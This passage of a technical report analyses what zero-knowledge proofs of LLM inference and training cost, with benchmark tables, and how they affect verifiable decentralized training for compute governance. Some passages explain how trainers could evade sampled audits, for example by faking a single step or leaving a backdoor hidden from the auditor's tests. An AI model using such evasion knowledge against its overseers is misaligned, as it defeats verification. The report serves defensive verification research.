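One source of the overhead is the arithmetic. A GPU has to build a multiplication of two 256-bit numbers from smaller ones, which takes 8 × 8 = 64 multiplications with 32-bit pieces, and more to find the remainder. Xia and colleagues measured a limit of about 19 trillion integer instructions per second on an Nvidia A100, which allows at most 300 billion 256-bit multiplications per second. The same chip's tensor cores, the units built for AI, can do about 156 trillion 16-bit multiplications per second, over 500 times as many.

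The prover also needs memory for the witness, which includes intermediate values that ordinary inference can discard immediately after use. At 2,048 tokens, each layer of LLaMA-2-7B has 134 million attention scores, which take up 4.3 gigabytes at 32 bytes each, and zkLLM then splits each score into five pieces.

The prover has to process all these data to commit to them. Some provers combine the values with points on an elliptic curve, which requires adding millions of points. Others encode the values with an error-correcting code and hash the result. Xia and colleagues cite a hash-based scheme that took 463 seconds on a server processor to commit to 2²⁸ values, only about 1.1 gigabytes, and prove one statement about them.

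Data movement is the fourth cause. It took at most 8% of the proving time where Xia and colleagues could measure it, but some proofs stopped because they ran out of memory. They tested DeepProve, which Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues designed to prove complete answers (*DeepProve*, 2026). With a model of only 270 million parameters, it needed 60 GB of main memory for 64 tokens and 260 GB for 1,024. It also failed on a 40 GB GPU but worked on an 80 GB one.

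The next table gives the shares of proving time that Xia and colleagues measured in November 2026. They tested Expander and ZKTorch, which are general provers, on individual parts of a model.

| Prover and workload | Generating the witness | Commitments and openings | Largest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, one 7B layer, 1,024 tokens | 32% | openings 36% | openings |
| zkLLM, one 7B layer, 2,048 tokens | 44% | openings 26% | witness |
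| DeepProve, 270M model on a GPU | 3–19% | 23–34% | sumcheck and lookups, not separable |
| Expander, one transformer block | almost none | 2–6% | sumcheck, 80–85% |
| ZKTorch, one feed-forward block | 14% | commitments 56% | commitments |

Which step takes the most proving time depends on the prover and, even for one prover, on the length of the text. Doubling the input to zkLLM raised its proving time only 1.4-fold, from 33.6 to 47.8 seconds. The weights stay the same however long the text is, so a longer text spreads the work of opening them over more tokens.

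### The benchmarks

Gailly and colleagues prove the complete text in one pass, using the same prefill shortcut as the checkers in the previous section. For a 500-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt, the proof covers 1,500 tokens. Proving each answer token separately would cover about 625,000 tokens in total, because each proof would cover all the preceding text again.

They report 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. Those rates are hard to compare with the result in *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which proves one pass of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds. Xia and colleagues infer that the input was 32 tokens long. At that length, proving takes about 0.7 seconds per input token, but a pass produces only one new token, so proving each generated token takes more than 20 seconds.

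DeepProve's published rates also leave out part of the work. Xia and colleagues ran it with 512 tokens on a processor and got 57 tokens per minute, close to the 64 its developers had reported for that setting. But DeepProve's proving timer starts only after the program runs the rounded model and records the witness, and those two steps took 67% of the total time. With them included, the job took 1,615 seconds, or 19 tokens per minute.

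*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs with hashes, so different machines can prove different layers at once. Wang measured complete blocks (one attention part and one feed-forward part) only up to a width of 128, compared with 768 for the smallest GPT-2. The GPT-2 figure of 68 seconds per block on a GPU is a projection, and would total about 14 minutes for 12 blocks.

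The fastest claimed speed comes from Attestable, a company that announced its prover and $20 million in funding in August 2026. Its technical post, as quoted in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, gives 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one Nvidia H100, using a single sequence of 16,000 tokens, the longest the prover supports. With four sequences of 4,000 tokens, the reported speed is 77 tokens per second. The prover rounds all matrix products to 8-bit integers. Attestable describes the figures as alpha results.

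In the table, dashes mark missing figures.

| Prover | Model | Hardware | Input tokens | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B | A100, 40 GB | 2,048 | 803 s | 188 kB | 3.95 s | Sun and colleagues |
| zkLLM, re-measured | one layer of LLaMA-2-7B | A100, 40 GB | 2,048 | 47.8 s | – | – | Xia and colleagues |
| zkLLMPoT | 13B | A100, 40 GB | 512 | 131 s | – | under 0.5 s | *zkLLMPoT* |
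| zkGPT | GPT-2 | CPU server | 32 (inferred) | 21.8 s | – | – | Xia and colleagues |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | CPU server | whole sequence | 174 tokens/min | – | 1–3.7 s | Gailly and colleagues |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 270M | CPU server | whole sequence | 86 tokens/min | – | 1–3.7 s | Gailly and colleagues |
| DeepProve, re-measured | Gemma 3 270M | A100, 80 GB | 1,024 | 1,278 s | 18.1 MB | 5.1 s | Xia and colleagues |
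| NanoZK | one block of width 128 | CPU | – | 94 s | 5.7 kB | 1.7 s | Wang |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | H100 | 16,000 | 53 tokens/s | 4.4–7.9 MiB | 0.16–0.65 s | noze |

The rows also differ in how much of inference they prove. Gailly and colleagues say that zkLLM covers only specific components, such as softmax, while Sun and colleagues present it as proving the entire process. Xia and colleagues found that a proof still passed after they changed the weights in a refactored version of zkLLM's public code, which they treat as a limitation of the code. A complete proof might therefore take longer than the times listed for zkLLM.

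The timings also vary a lot between tests. For LLaMA-2-7B, Sun and colleagues report 620 seconds, the earlier comparison with the random-path protocol gave 388 seconds, and Xia and colleagues' figure for one layer implies about 1,530 seconds for all 32 layers.

Spread over several machines, DeepProve reached 1,855 tokens per minute, which shortens the wait but not the total machine time.

### How the denominator decides the headline

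At 53 tokens per second, Attestable appears to add almost no overhead. Decode speed is limited by how fast the GPU can read the weights from memory. Gemma 4 31B takes up 62 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and an H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so one user receives at most 54 tokens per second. Proving the answer would therefore be about as fast as generating it.

However, a provider rarely devotes an H100 to one user. If the chip serves 20 users with each reading of the weights, it generates up to 1,080 tokens per second. Computing speed limits prefill. The model needs 2 × 31 billion = 62 billion FLOP per token, so a chip that sustains 400 trillion FLOP per second processes about 6,500 tokens per second. The table compares the prover's rate with each of these rates.

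| Plain run on one H100 | Tokens per second | Proving time relative to plain run |
|---|---|---|
| Decode for one user, 16-bit weights | 54 | 1 |
| Decode for one user, 8-bit weights | 108 | 2 |
| Decode for 20 users, 16-bit weights | 1,080 | 20 |
| Prefill | 6,500 | 120 |

The last column is v in the accounting formula, and the overhead multiple is 1 + v if proving is additional to generating the answer. For a long document with a short answer, prefill is the right comparison and gives a multiple of about 120. The 16,000-token benchmark probably resembles this case, if the 53 tokens per second include the prompt. For a long answer to a short prompt, the multiple is closer to 20, provided the provider keeps its GPU busy. A multiple of 2 would apply only if the provider left most of its hardware capacity unused.

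Even these figures are uncertain. The FLOP rule leaves out attention, which slows a plain run on 16,000 tokens, so the ratio of 120 is somewhat too high. But an H100 can do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, so a plain run using 8-bit would push the ratio toward 240. More fundamentally, noze notes that Attestable hasn't published its total proving time, memory use or proof system, so outsiders can't rerun the benchmark or check the security claims. If 53 tokens per second covers the full proof, a 16,000-token text takes about five minutes to prove.

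The denominator matters just as much for zkLLM. Xia and colleagues found that proving one 7B layer took 341 times as long as running it at 1,024 tokens, and 249 times as long at 2,048. The second ratio implies that the plain layer took 47.8 / 249 = 0.19 seconds. But the layer has about 202 million weights, so by the 2 × parameters rule it needs

2 × 202 million × 2,048 ≈ 8.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP

and doing that in 0.19 seconds uses only about 1.4% of an A100's peak speed. A well-run data center might reach 150 trillion FLOP per second, about half the peak, and would finish the layer in 6 milliseconds. The same proof would then be about 8,000 times slower than the plain run. The developers' own time for the 13B model, 803 seconds, gives a ratio of about 2,300 on this basis.

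Developers' ratios vary just as widely. According to Xia and colleagues, Gailly and colleagues report ratios between 24 and about 1,000 for DeepProve. For planning, it is safer to divide the machine time per token by the time a busy GPU would need for the same work. On that basis, v is in the thousands for zkLLM and perhaps 20 to 120 for Attestable. Statistical checks of the same answer would take at most about a third of the compute used to generate it.

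### Faster hardware

Faster chips usually speed up only part of the proof, so the whole proof speeds up by less than their headline figures. If a chip made zkLLM's openings instantaneous, a 2,048-token proof would still take 74% of its original time, making it only 1.3 times as fast. Xia and colleagues describe Chimera, a GPU system that made sumcheck 8 times faster but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. Those figures imply that sumcheck took about 24 to 45% of the original time.

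Custom chips can generate proofs faster than GPUs. In Xia and colleagues' review of 20 hardware designs, two that handle full proofs have reported speedups of 12 and 46 times over GPUs. But researchers tested only three of the 20 on neural networks, all of them small image models. Nine designs mainly speed up operations that matter most in older proof systems, and none is built around lookups, which take up much of the proving time for language models. Only one speeds up witness generation. Proof systems also change quickly, so a specialized chip may be out of date before it ships.

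Using the AI chips that providers already own may be more practical. TensorZKP, another system in the review, rewrites the arithmetic of a proof as small matrix products that tensor cores can compute. It was 36 times faster than a prover using the ordinary parts of a GPU, though the test did not involve a neural network. If the same gain applied to all of zkLLM's work, the ratio of 2,300 would fall to about 60. This makes Attestable's claim plausible but doesn't confirm it.

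The savings from separate software changes don't always add up either. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM that should each have saved time, such as keeping data on the GPU instead of writing them to disk. Proving one layer took 29.1 seconds before the changes and 29.0 seconds after. Some of the changes helped, but others slowed down different parts of the program by nearly as much.

### Proof-friendly numbers

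A better choice of numbers could reduce several of the costs at once. If weights and activations are 8-bit integers between −127 and 127, a sum of 4,096 products can't exceed

4,096 × 127 × 127 ≈ 66 million

which fits easily below a 31-bit prime. Each value in the proof then takes 4 bytes instead of 32, and a multiplication takes a few instructions instead of 64 or more. The drawback is that random challenges from such a small field would be too easy to guess. With a 31-bit prime, a cheating prover would have about a one in a billion chance of escaping in each round of sumcheck, and it could try many times. Provers therefore draw the challenges from a larger field built on top of the small one, which takes back some of the savings.

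The measured gain from hash-based commitments is modest so far. On one transformer block, Xia and colleagues found that hash-based commitments over a 31-bit field cut proving time by about a third and checking time by 60% compared with elliptic-curve commitments over a large field, but made the proof seven times larger. *Sable* mentions another hash-based system, which uses a 64-bit field and hides the weights. Its proofs are about 18.8 megabytes per request, 100 times the size of zkLLM's, which is small enough for an auditor to download but large to attach to a chat message.

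Integers would help more if the provider also served the integer model to its customers. It could then record the witness while generating the answer, instead of running a rounded copy of the model afterward. For zkLLM at 2,048 tokens, this would cut proving time by up to 44%. The proof would also cover the exact model the customer used. Xia and colleagues report that 12-bit integers closely preserve the output of small language models. It is still unknown whether 8-bit integers do the same for the largest models in a format that proof systems can use.

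DeStefano and colleagues avoid the rounding problem in a different way. Their prover shows that each equation holds within a small error, similar to the error in ordinary computer arithmetic, so a division or square root takes one equation instead of dozens. They set a limit of 1,000 times the plain computation and say they meet it for some kinds of work. Their tests included GPT-2. The method is more flexible than a prover built for one type of model, but it isn't designed to hide the provider's data.

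The overhead could still fall. Matrix products make up most of the computation in ordinary inference, and proving them already takes only about a thousandth as many operations as computing them. The remaining proving work comes mostly from lookups and commitments, which grow with the number of intermediate values. A model with fewer intermediate values, or with a simpler replacement for softmax, might therefore reduce the overhead as much as a new chip would, but the provider would have to choose that design before training.

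## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A proof of inference covers one forward pass through a model with fixed weights. Each training step adds a backward pass and a weight update, and a training run has thousands or millions of steps.

### What a training step adds

For each matrix product in the forward pass, the backward pass adds two more. Sumcheck proves all three the same way, and lookup tables can handle the derivatives of softmax and similar functions. The witness grows because it includes the gradients. For a fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues cite a total of about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory across all layers. The proof can run on one 80 GB GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

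The optimizer adds work for every weight that inference doesn't need. AdamW uses a square root and a division to compute each weight's change, so one training step for a model with 7 billion weights takes 7 billion of each.

Training changes the weights at every step, so each step needs a new commitment to them, whereas an inference provider commits only once. zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, committing to the weights over 10,000 steps would take 114 days of GPU time, and including AdamW's two running averages would roughly triple that.

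Finally, the proofs have to form a chain, with each training step starting from the weights the previous step produced. If a verifier needed three seconds per step, checking a million separate proofs would take 35 days. With recursive proofs, each new proof covers one training step and the check of the previous proof, so the verifier only needs to check the final proof.

Researchers have built zero-knowledge proofs of training for small networks. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proved one update of an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters in under a second. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, which adds a recursive chain linking the proofs of successive updates. Its final proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes 103 milliseconds to check, however long the training run. But each step took 22 minutes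 to prove for VGG-11, an image network that also has 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 153 days.

### Three claims about a training run

A proof of training can establish one of these claims:

- Every step followed the declared program on the declared data.
- A random sample of the steps did.
- The final checkpoint reaches a stated loss on texts that an auditor chose after the trainer had committed to the weights.

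Proving every training step takes more computation the longer the run is. Proving only a sample of the steps lets the trainer and the auditor choose the amount of computation, but may miss some false steps. Proving the final loss takes the same amount of computation however long the run is, because the proof doesn't cover how the trainer obtained the weights.

### Proving a fine-tuning step

LoRA fine-tuning avoids most of the repeated commitments. The base weights stay frozen, so the prover commits to them once, and only the small added matrices change. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved single LoRA steps for six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. An earlier version, *zkLoRA* (2025), specifies that the added matrices modify only one weight matrix in each attention layer.

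On an 80 GB A100, VeriLoRA took 122 seconds to prove a step on a single text for the smallest model and 249 seconds for the largest. Committing to the weights took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking the proof took less than four seconds. The weight update accounted for at most about 0.2 seconds of the proving time because so few weights change. VeriLoRA also proves the update using only matrix additions and multiplications, which are enough for plain gradient descent but not for AdamW.

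In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) aim to prove a complete fine-tuning run, including which data it used and under what licenses. Xia and colleagues list that paper's proving time as 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, but did not find the model size, so we can't calculate an overhead.

### How much slower is a proved step?

Liao and colleagues say that proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. Xia and colleagues measured the same software in November 2026 and found that proving took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long. The table shows both results. The plain times in its last three rows were calculated here by dividing the proving time by the reported ratio.

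| Measurement | Proving time | Plain step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, 3B model | 122 s | 0.89 s | 137 |
| Xia and colleagues, 7B model, 64 tokens | 38 s | 0.008 s | 5,000 |
| Xia and colleagues, 7B model, 512 tokens | 76 s | 0.008 s | 9,000 |
| Xia and colleagues, 7B model, 2,048 tokens | 253 s | 0.023 s | 11,100 |

The proving times are similar, so nearly all of the gap comes from the time taken by the plain step. Liao and colleagues' own figures give a ratio of 137, not 1,000. They measured 1.12 seconds for a plain step on a 7-billion-parameter model, about 50 times longer than the slowest plain step implied by the later measurements.

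A FLOP count shows which baseline is more plausible. Frozen weights need no gradients of their own, so a LoRA step takes about 4 × parameters × tokens instead of 6:

4 × 7 billion × 2,048 ≈ 5.7 × 10¹³ FLOP

An A100 at peak speed would need 0.18 seconds for this step, so a time of 0.023 seconds without a proof is impossible for the whole model. Xia and colleagues don't state what their baseline covers, but it is probably only part of the model. At half the chip's peak speed, the step takes 0.37 seconds and the ratio is about 690. A ratio of 1,000 is therefore a reasonable round figure for planning, although neither team's baseline produces it. If the later proofs also covered only part of the model, the true ratio would be in the thousands.

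Proving takes more time per token for very short texts. The prover took 0.6 seconds per token at 64 tokens but 0.12 seconds at 2,048, largely because opening the fixed weights takes about 11.5 seconds regardless of length.

Even this overhead may be acceptable for a small job. Proving 1,000 steps of 2,048 tokens would take about 70 hours on one GPU and cost $140 at $2 per GPU-hour, compared with about 20 cents for the training itself. A hospital that must show how it adapted a model could afford that. For Covenant-72B's 295,000 GPU-hours of accepted work, a thousandfold overhead would cost almost $600 million.

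### Proving a sample

The obvious way to reduce the overhead is to prove only a sample of the training steps, chosen after the trainer has committed to all of them. Xia and colleagues call this "commit first, prove later". According to Liao and colleagues, an older system, VeriML, already worked this way for very simple models.

If a proved step costs c times as much as a plain one, the checking cost is

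v = share of steps proved × c

By the sampling formula for reruns, catching k false steps with 95% probability requires proving a share of about 3/k. With c = 1,000, this gives:

| Share of steps proved | v | Overhead multiple | False steps needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 1,001 | 1 (always caught) |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 11 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 2 | about 3,000 |
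| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.1 | about 30,000 |

The table leaves out the cost of recording the run. Proving one step in 1,000 doubles the total cost. Three thousand false steps would be 30% of a run with 10,000 steps but only 0.3% of a run with a million.

If a trainer skips a tenth of the work, 50 random checks will almost always expose it. Those checks would take as much compute here as 50,000 plain steps, so v is 0.05 in a run of a million steps and 5 in a run of 10,000. Sampled proofs are therefore best suited to detecting large-scale cheating in long runs, and will rarely catch an attacker who needs only one false step.

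Rerunning the same sample would give the same detection rates for a thousandth of the checking cost. The trainer pays more for a zero-knowledge proof to keep the weights and data hidden from the auditor.

### Proving only the result

*zkLLMPoT* leaves all the training steps out of the proof. The auditor first decides what to measure, such as the loss on medical text, and what range of values to accept. The trainer then commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after this commitment, so the trainer can't tune the model to them. The trainer runs the model on the texts and proves the resulting loss.

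For a 512-token text, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Committing to each of the smaller models takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but only once per checkpoint. Compared with the cost of training a model, v is practically zero.

These times are sums of separate benchmarks on artificial inputs, with some values interpolated. They cover the main operations of the forward pass, but they don't come from a complete proof for a real model, which could take longer.

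One text may also be too little evidence. *zkLLMPoT* cites a case in which further training on biomedical text lowered the loss from 1.32 to 0.99. If token losses are independent, with an assumed standard deviation of 2.5, the average over 512 tokens has a standard error of 0.11. Using sixteen texts would reduce this to under 0.03, enough to tell such models apart clearly, and the proofs would take 11 to 16 minutes for the smaller models.

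The low cost reflects how much the proof leaves out. It doesn't cover:

- the backward passes, the optimizer or any earlier version of the weights
- the training data, including whether the trainer had the right to use them
- the number of steps or the amount of compute
- the model's behavior on texts the auditor didn't choose, so a backdoor could remain hidden

A company that copied a competitor's weights could produce the same proof as the company that trained them. The proof also doesn't show that the model is as large as its declared architecture suggests. Xia and colleagues mention an attack in which a provider keeps the declared architecture but picks weights that make most of the computation trivial. Such a model would still have to reach the stated loss, so the auditor still learns something about how good it is.

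*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) proves that the finished model is close to an optimum, which also avoids proving the whole training process. This makes sense for simple models with a well-defined best solution, but nobody knows how to identify one for a large language model.

### A proposal for frontier training

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that sampled proofs could work even for the largest pretraining runs. They expect a deployable prototype within about 36 months, at an extra cost of 2 to 10%. Nobody has built the system yet. It would work like this:

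1. Before training, the trainer publishes a commitment to the dataset, the initial weights and a private description of the training step. The auditor picks some of the data at random, and the trainer proves one step on them.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step. The trainer publishes the hashes as a chain, so it can't change earlier ones. It also stores the weights from the last 100 steps, which take up 81 terabytes for a 405-billion-parameter model.
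3. A device that the auditor trusts hashes the data passing between machines. Without this device, the trainer could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place.
4. The auditor picks a step and an operation in it, such as one matrix product. The trainer reruns the step, then proves that the values match the published hashes and that 4,605 randomly chosen entries of the product are correct.

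If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that all 4,605 samples miss them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. If only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, that chance is 63%.

The trainer can also commit in advance to a limit, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Each proof then updates a running total and shows that it is still below the limit, which could be useful in agreements between states.

The proofs use a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a system that can prove the execution of ordinary programs, with added circuits for GPU arithmetic. VeriLoRA and *zkLLMPoT* prove a version of the computation rounded to whole numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the floating-point operations that the GPU performed, including their rounding.

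They estimate the cost of checking a run of 100,000 steps with a budget of $100 million as follows:

| Check | Number | Time each on 1,024 GPUs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | 20 s | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 500 | 1.8 min | $30,000 |
| Six layers in a row | 100 | 11 min | $36,000 |
| All layers, forward and backward | 10 | 7 h | $140,000 |

The total of $326,000 is 0.33% of the budget. The trainer would also pay 1.6 to 8.2% for making the GPUs add in a fixed order and 0.5 to 1.5% for hashing.

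### Testing the estimate

The overhead estimate for fixed-order arithmetic looks reasonable, and may even be too high. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter model and eight GPUs, measured an overhead of 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% for 8,192. Splitting layers across GPUs would add to this, because the communication settings that gave a fixed order reduced bandwidth by 64 to 89%. But FoldAttention, published three months later, reduced the slowdown to 0.5% for a smaller model.

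The proofs take far more computation than the training they cover. The calculation for "all layers" uses only 2,048 tokens. Training a 405-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or about 12 seconds on one GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The proof takes 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, or about 26 million GPU-seconds. This is roughly 2 million times the GPU time of the training, even though the proof checks only a few thousand entries of each matrix. VeriLoRA's ratio is closer to 1,000, and it covers every entry.

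Sumcheck relies on exact arithmetic, but floating-point operations round their results, so here the prover has to go through each sampled entry one multiplication and addition at a time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues contrast their 2 to 10% overhead with an earlier estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Their saving comes from proving only a tiny part of the run, not from a faster proof.

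Real training steps also use far more than 2,048 tokens. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which works out to about 156 million tokens per step over 100,000 steps. Each entry of a weight's gradient is a sum over all of those tokens. At the same proving speed and $2 per GPU-hour, checking 4,605 entries of every weight gradient in a single step would cost about $32 million. The auditor could instead check the contribution of 2,048 tokens, but that is only about 1/76,000 of the step.

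The 10,000 single-operation checks, which cost $326,000 in total, are practically certain to detect fraud if a trainer completely fakes 1% of the steps. If the trainer fakes only one step, the chance of detection is about 10%, and it is much lower if only one operation is changed. The design is therefore credible against large-scale fraud, but like every other sampling method, it is weak against a well-placed backdoor.

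Changing the number format might help more than speeding up provers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that training in 8-bit integers would remove the rounding problem and allow much faster checks of matrix products, although no frontier developer trains entirely this way. Sums in CertiSum's 4-bit training are often exact, so it might offer some of the same benefit.

### What remains to be solved

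Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which nobody has done in a GPU's own floating-point arithmetic for a complete language model. Their first target is a transformer with just one million parameters. If that turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. Two related problems are finding a shortcut for checking floating-point matrix products and reducing the work per multiplication.

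Several problems concern hardware. The design needs faster fixed-order attention, exact descriptions of how each type of chip rounds, and a network device that can hash more than 400 gigabits per second. It also needs a way to match the bytes on the cable to parts of the model, and a way to observe the traffic between GPUs inside one machine, which the network device can't see. A run of this size would also have roughly 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors, each of which looks the same as tampering.

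The design still needs a tool for converting ordinary training code into the required description. It also doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning or runs spread over several sites, which excludes much of current frontier training and all the decentralized runs described earlier. In a run like Covenant-72B, peers exchange one compressed update after every 30 inner steps, so a device monitoring the network would not capture the steps in between.

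## Adding up the cost: uncompetitive or only slower?

The table applies the accounting formula, (L / u) × (R + v), to three kinds of training run. The last column shows the total with every input at its most favorable plausible value, then with every input at its least favorable.

| Case | L | u | R | v | Multiple | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner, several sites, no proof | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.0–1.3 |
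| Open network of 20 replicas, with filtering and 10% of steps rerun | 1.79 | 0.945 | 1.44 | 0.10 | 2.9 | 1.7–6.1 |
| The same network with every step proved | 1.79 | 0.945 | 1.44 | 1,000 | 1,900 | 900–26,000 |

A company that spreads the work across several of its own sites loses almost nothing. An open network needs about three times the compute, which would put it only months behind a frontier company if it had as many machines. It has far fewer, and that matters more than the extra compute it needs. Proving every step is uncompetitive across the whole range of overhead estimates.

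### One owner with several sites

The 1.05 comes from Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt training run, roughly ten times the power of the largest AI data centers in 2026. The design spreads 3.7 million GPUs over 23 sites near US gas plants with spare capacity and connects them with 4,800 km of dedicated fiber. The sites average their gradients after every batch, as in a plain run, so L is 1 and only u changes.

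A batch of 1.1 billion tokens takes about 5 seconds to compute. A signal needs 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. The gradients for 72 trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, take another

72 trillion × 16 bits / 6 petabits per second ≈ 190 ms

Even if none of this overlaps with computing, it adds less than 5% to the run time, or at most five days to a 100-day run. Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but the fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data center buildings and another $150 billion for the GPU racks.

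With cheaper links, the owner would have to synchronize less often, and L would become the most important input. The DiLoCo experiments suggest an L of about 1.07 for four sites and 1.25 for eight, which gives the upper end of the range.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus while they can get the power. Long links add points of failure, getting permits in several states takes work, and a future training method might need more communication than the network can carry. But US utilities take more than 55 months to process a request to connect over 200 megawatts. For a company that is short of power, a five-day delay from the network is better than waiting years for one enormous site.

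### An open network

Most of the inputs for the second case come from Covenant-72B, and none of them is certain. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Plausible values | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Learning penalty, L | 1.2 to 2.0 | 2.0 to 3.3 |
| Utilization, u | 0.945 to 0.62 | 2.9 to 4.4 |
| Work paid for per unit used, R | 1.25 to 1.6 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| Checking, v | 0.05 to 0.3 | 2.8 to 3.3 |

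Utilization could raise the multiple most. The low value applies if Covenant-72B's stated bandwidth limits were literally true, so one unresolved discrepancy in one paper matters more here than the whole budget for checking. The learning penalty could lower the multiple most. If L were 1, the result would be

(1 / 0.945) × (1.44 + 0.10) ≈ 1.6

and most of the remaining overhead would be discarded work. An L near 1 isn't far-fetched for a very large model with a good optimizer and few replicas, but nobody has shown it with 20 replicas at 72 billion parameters.

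Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a separate simulator for a single developer who hides a training run across many small sites. He finds that training costs about three times as much over 100-megabit links as in one place. His efficiency factor covers the same losses as L, so its inverse can be compared with L. He also counts a loss that L leaves out. Each site's memory limits the size of the model, so adding sites only allows training the same model on more and more text, which uses compute inefficiently.

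| Sites | Parameters | Efficiency | Multiple from efficiency | Including the model-size limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91 billion | 0.80 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 160 billion | 0.60 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 34 | 160 billion | 0.37 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| 101 | 160 billion | 0.26 | 3.9 | 10.5 |
| 625 | 250 billion | 0.15 | 6.6 | 20 |

Interpolating between 7 and 34 sites gives an L of about 2.2 for 20 replicas, which would raise the second case from 2.9 to about 3.6. Rahman calls his extrapolations pessimistic. For still larger runs, he assumes that pairs of sites share one model and synchronize every 3 steps, and efficiency recovers to about 0.4. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because both use the experiments of Charles and colleagues and Covenant-72B's reported utilization. The last column also slightly overstates the penalty, since a smaller model trained on extra text takes less compute to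 run afterward.

### Proving every step

In the third case v matters most. Even if the provers don't have to wait for the network, the total is still about 1,800.

The thousandfold ratio probably understates the overhead of proving pretraining, because it comes from fine-tuning with frozen weights. Proving only one step in 10,000 would bring the multiple back to 2.9, the same as rerunning a tenth of the steps, but it would catch only large-scale cheating.

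### From multiples to delay

If the compute used for frontier training grows g-fold a year, a project with overhead multiple m reaches a given level of effective compute later by

delay in years = ln m / ln g

With g = 5, a multiple of 3 costs about 8 months and a multiple of 1,000 about 4.3 years.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives the fivefold rate, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. But this is an average since 2020 and would hardly show a recent slowdown, and there are two reasons to expect one. First, part of the growth came from training runs becoming 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI estimates that they will reach about nine months around 2027, after which running longer stops making economic sense. Without that contribution, 5-fold growth becomes about 3.6-fold. Second, chip production limits growth. The computing power of newly sold AI chips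 grows only 2.5-fold a year, and the top companies have exceeded that rate by taking a larger share of the total, which Epoch AI expects to become harder within a few years.

| Multiple | Frontier trend (5× a year) | Without longer runs (3.6×) | Chip production (2.5×) | Fixed budget (1.49×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 11 days | 14 days | 19 days | 6 weeks |
| 1.6 | 4 months | 4 months | 6 months | 14 months |
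| 3 | 8 months | 10 months | 14 months | 2.8 years |
| 1,000 | 4.3 years | 5.4 years | 7.5 years | 17 years |

The last column is for a project whose budget doesn't grow. It can only wait for better chips, whose performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, so a multiple of 3 means a delay of almost three years. The figure of 8 months applies only to a network whose spending grows as fast as the frontier companies' does.

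The conversion also assumes that the multiple stays the same as the network grows, and that the network's data and algorithms are as good as a frontier company's. It further assumes that the network starts with as much hardware as the company, which is far from true.

### The supply of machines

In December 2025, Epoch AI put the largest active network, the one training Covenant-72B, at about 1/300 of the capacity of a frontier data center. The largest completed runs had used about 1/1,000 of the compute of Grok 4, a frontier model from 2025. But decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, against 5-fold for the frontier. At those rates the gap shrinks fourfold a year and closes in about five years. (Epoch AI says five and a half.)

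The runs of 2026 don't continue that trend. The FLOP counts below use the 6 × parameters × tokens rule.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B (paper March 2026) | 72B | 1.1T | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (May 2026) | 8.6B | 500B | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100B | 1.1B | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Pluralis-13B (September 2026) | 13B | 62B | 4.9 × 10²¹ |

Each of the three later runs used less than a tenth of Covenant-72B's compute, but they had other aims. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* calls the 13-billion-parameter run a systems test, and Orion-100B lasted only two days. Still, decentralized training would have needed a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 to keep growing 20-fold.

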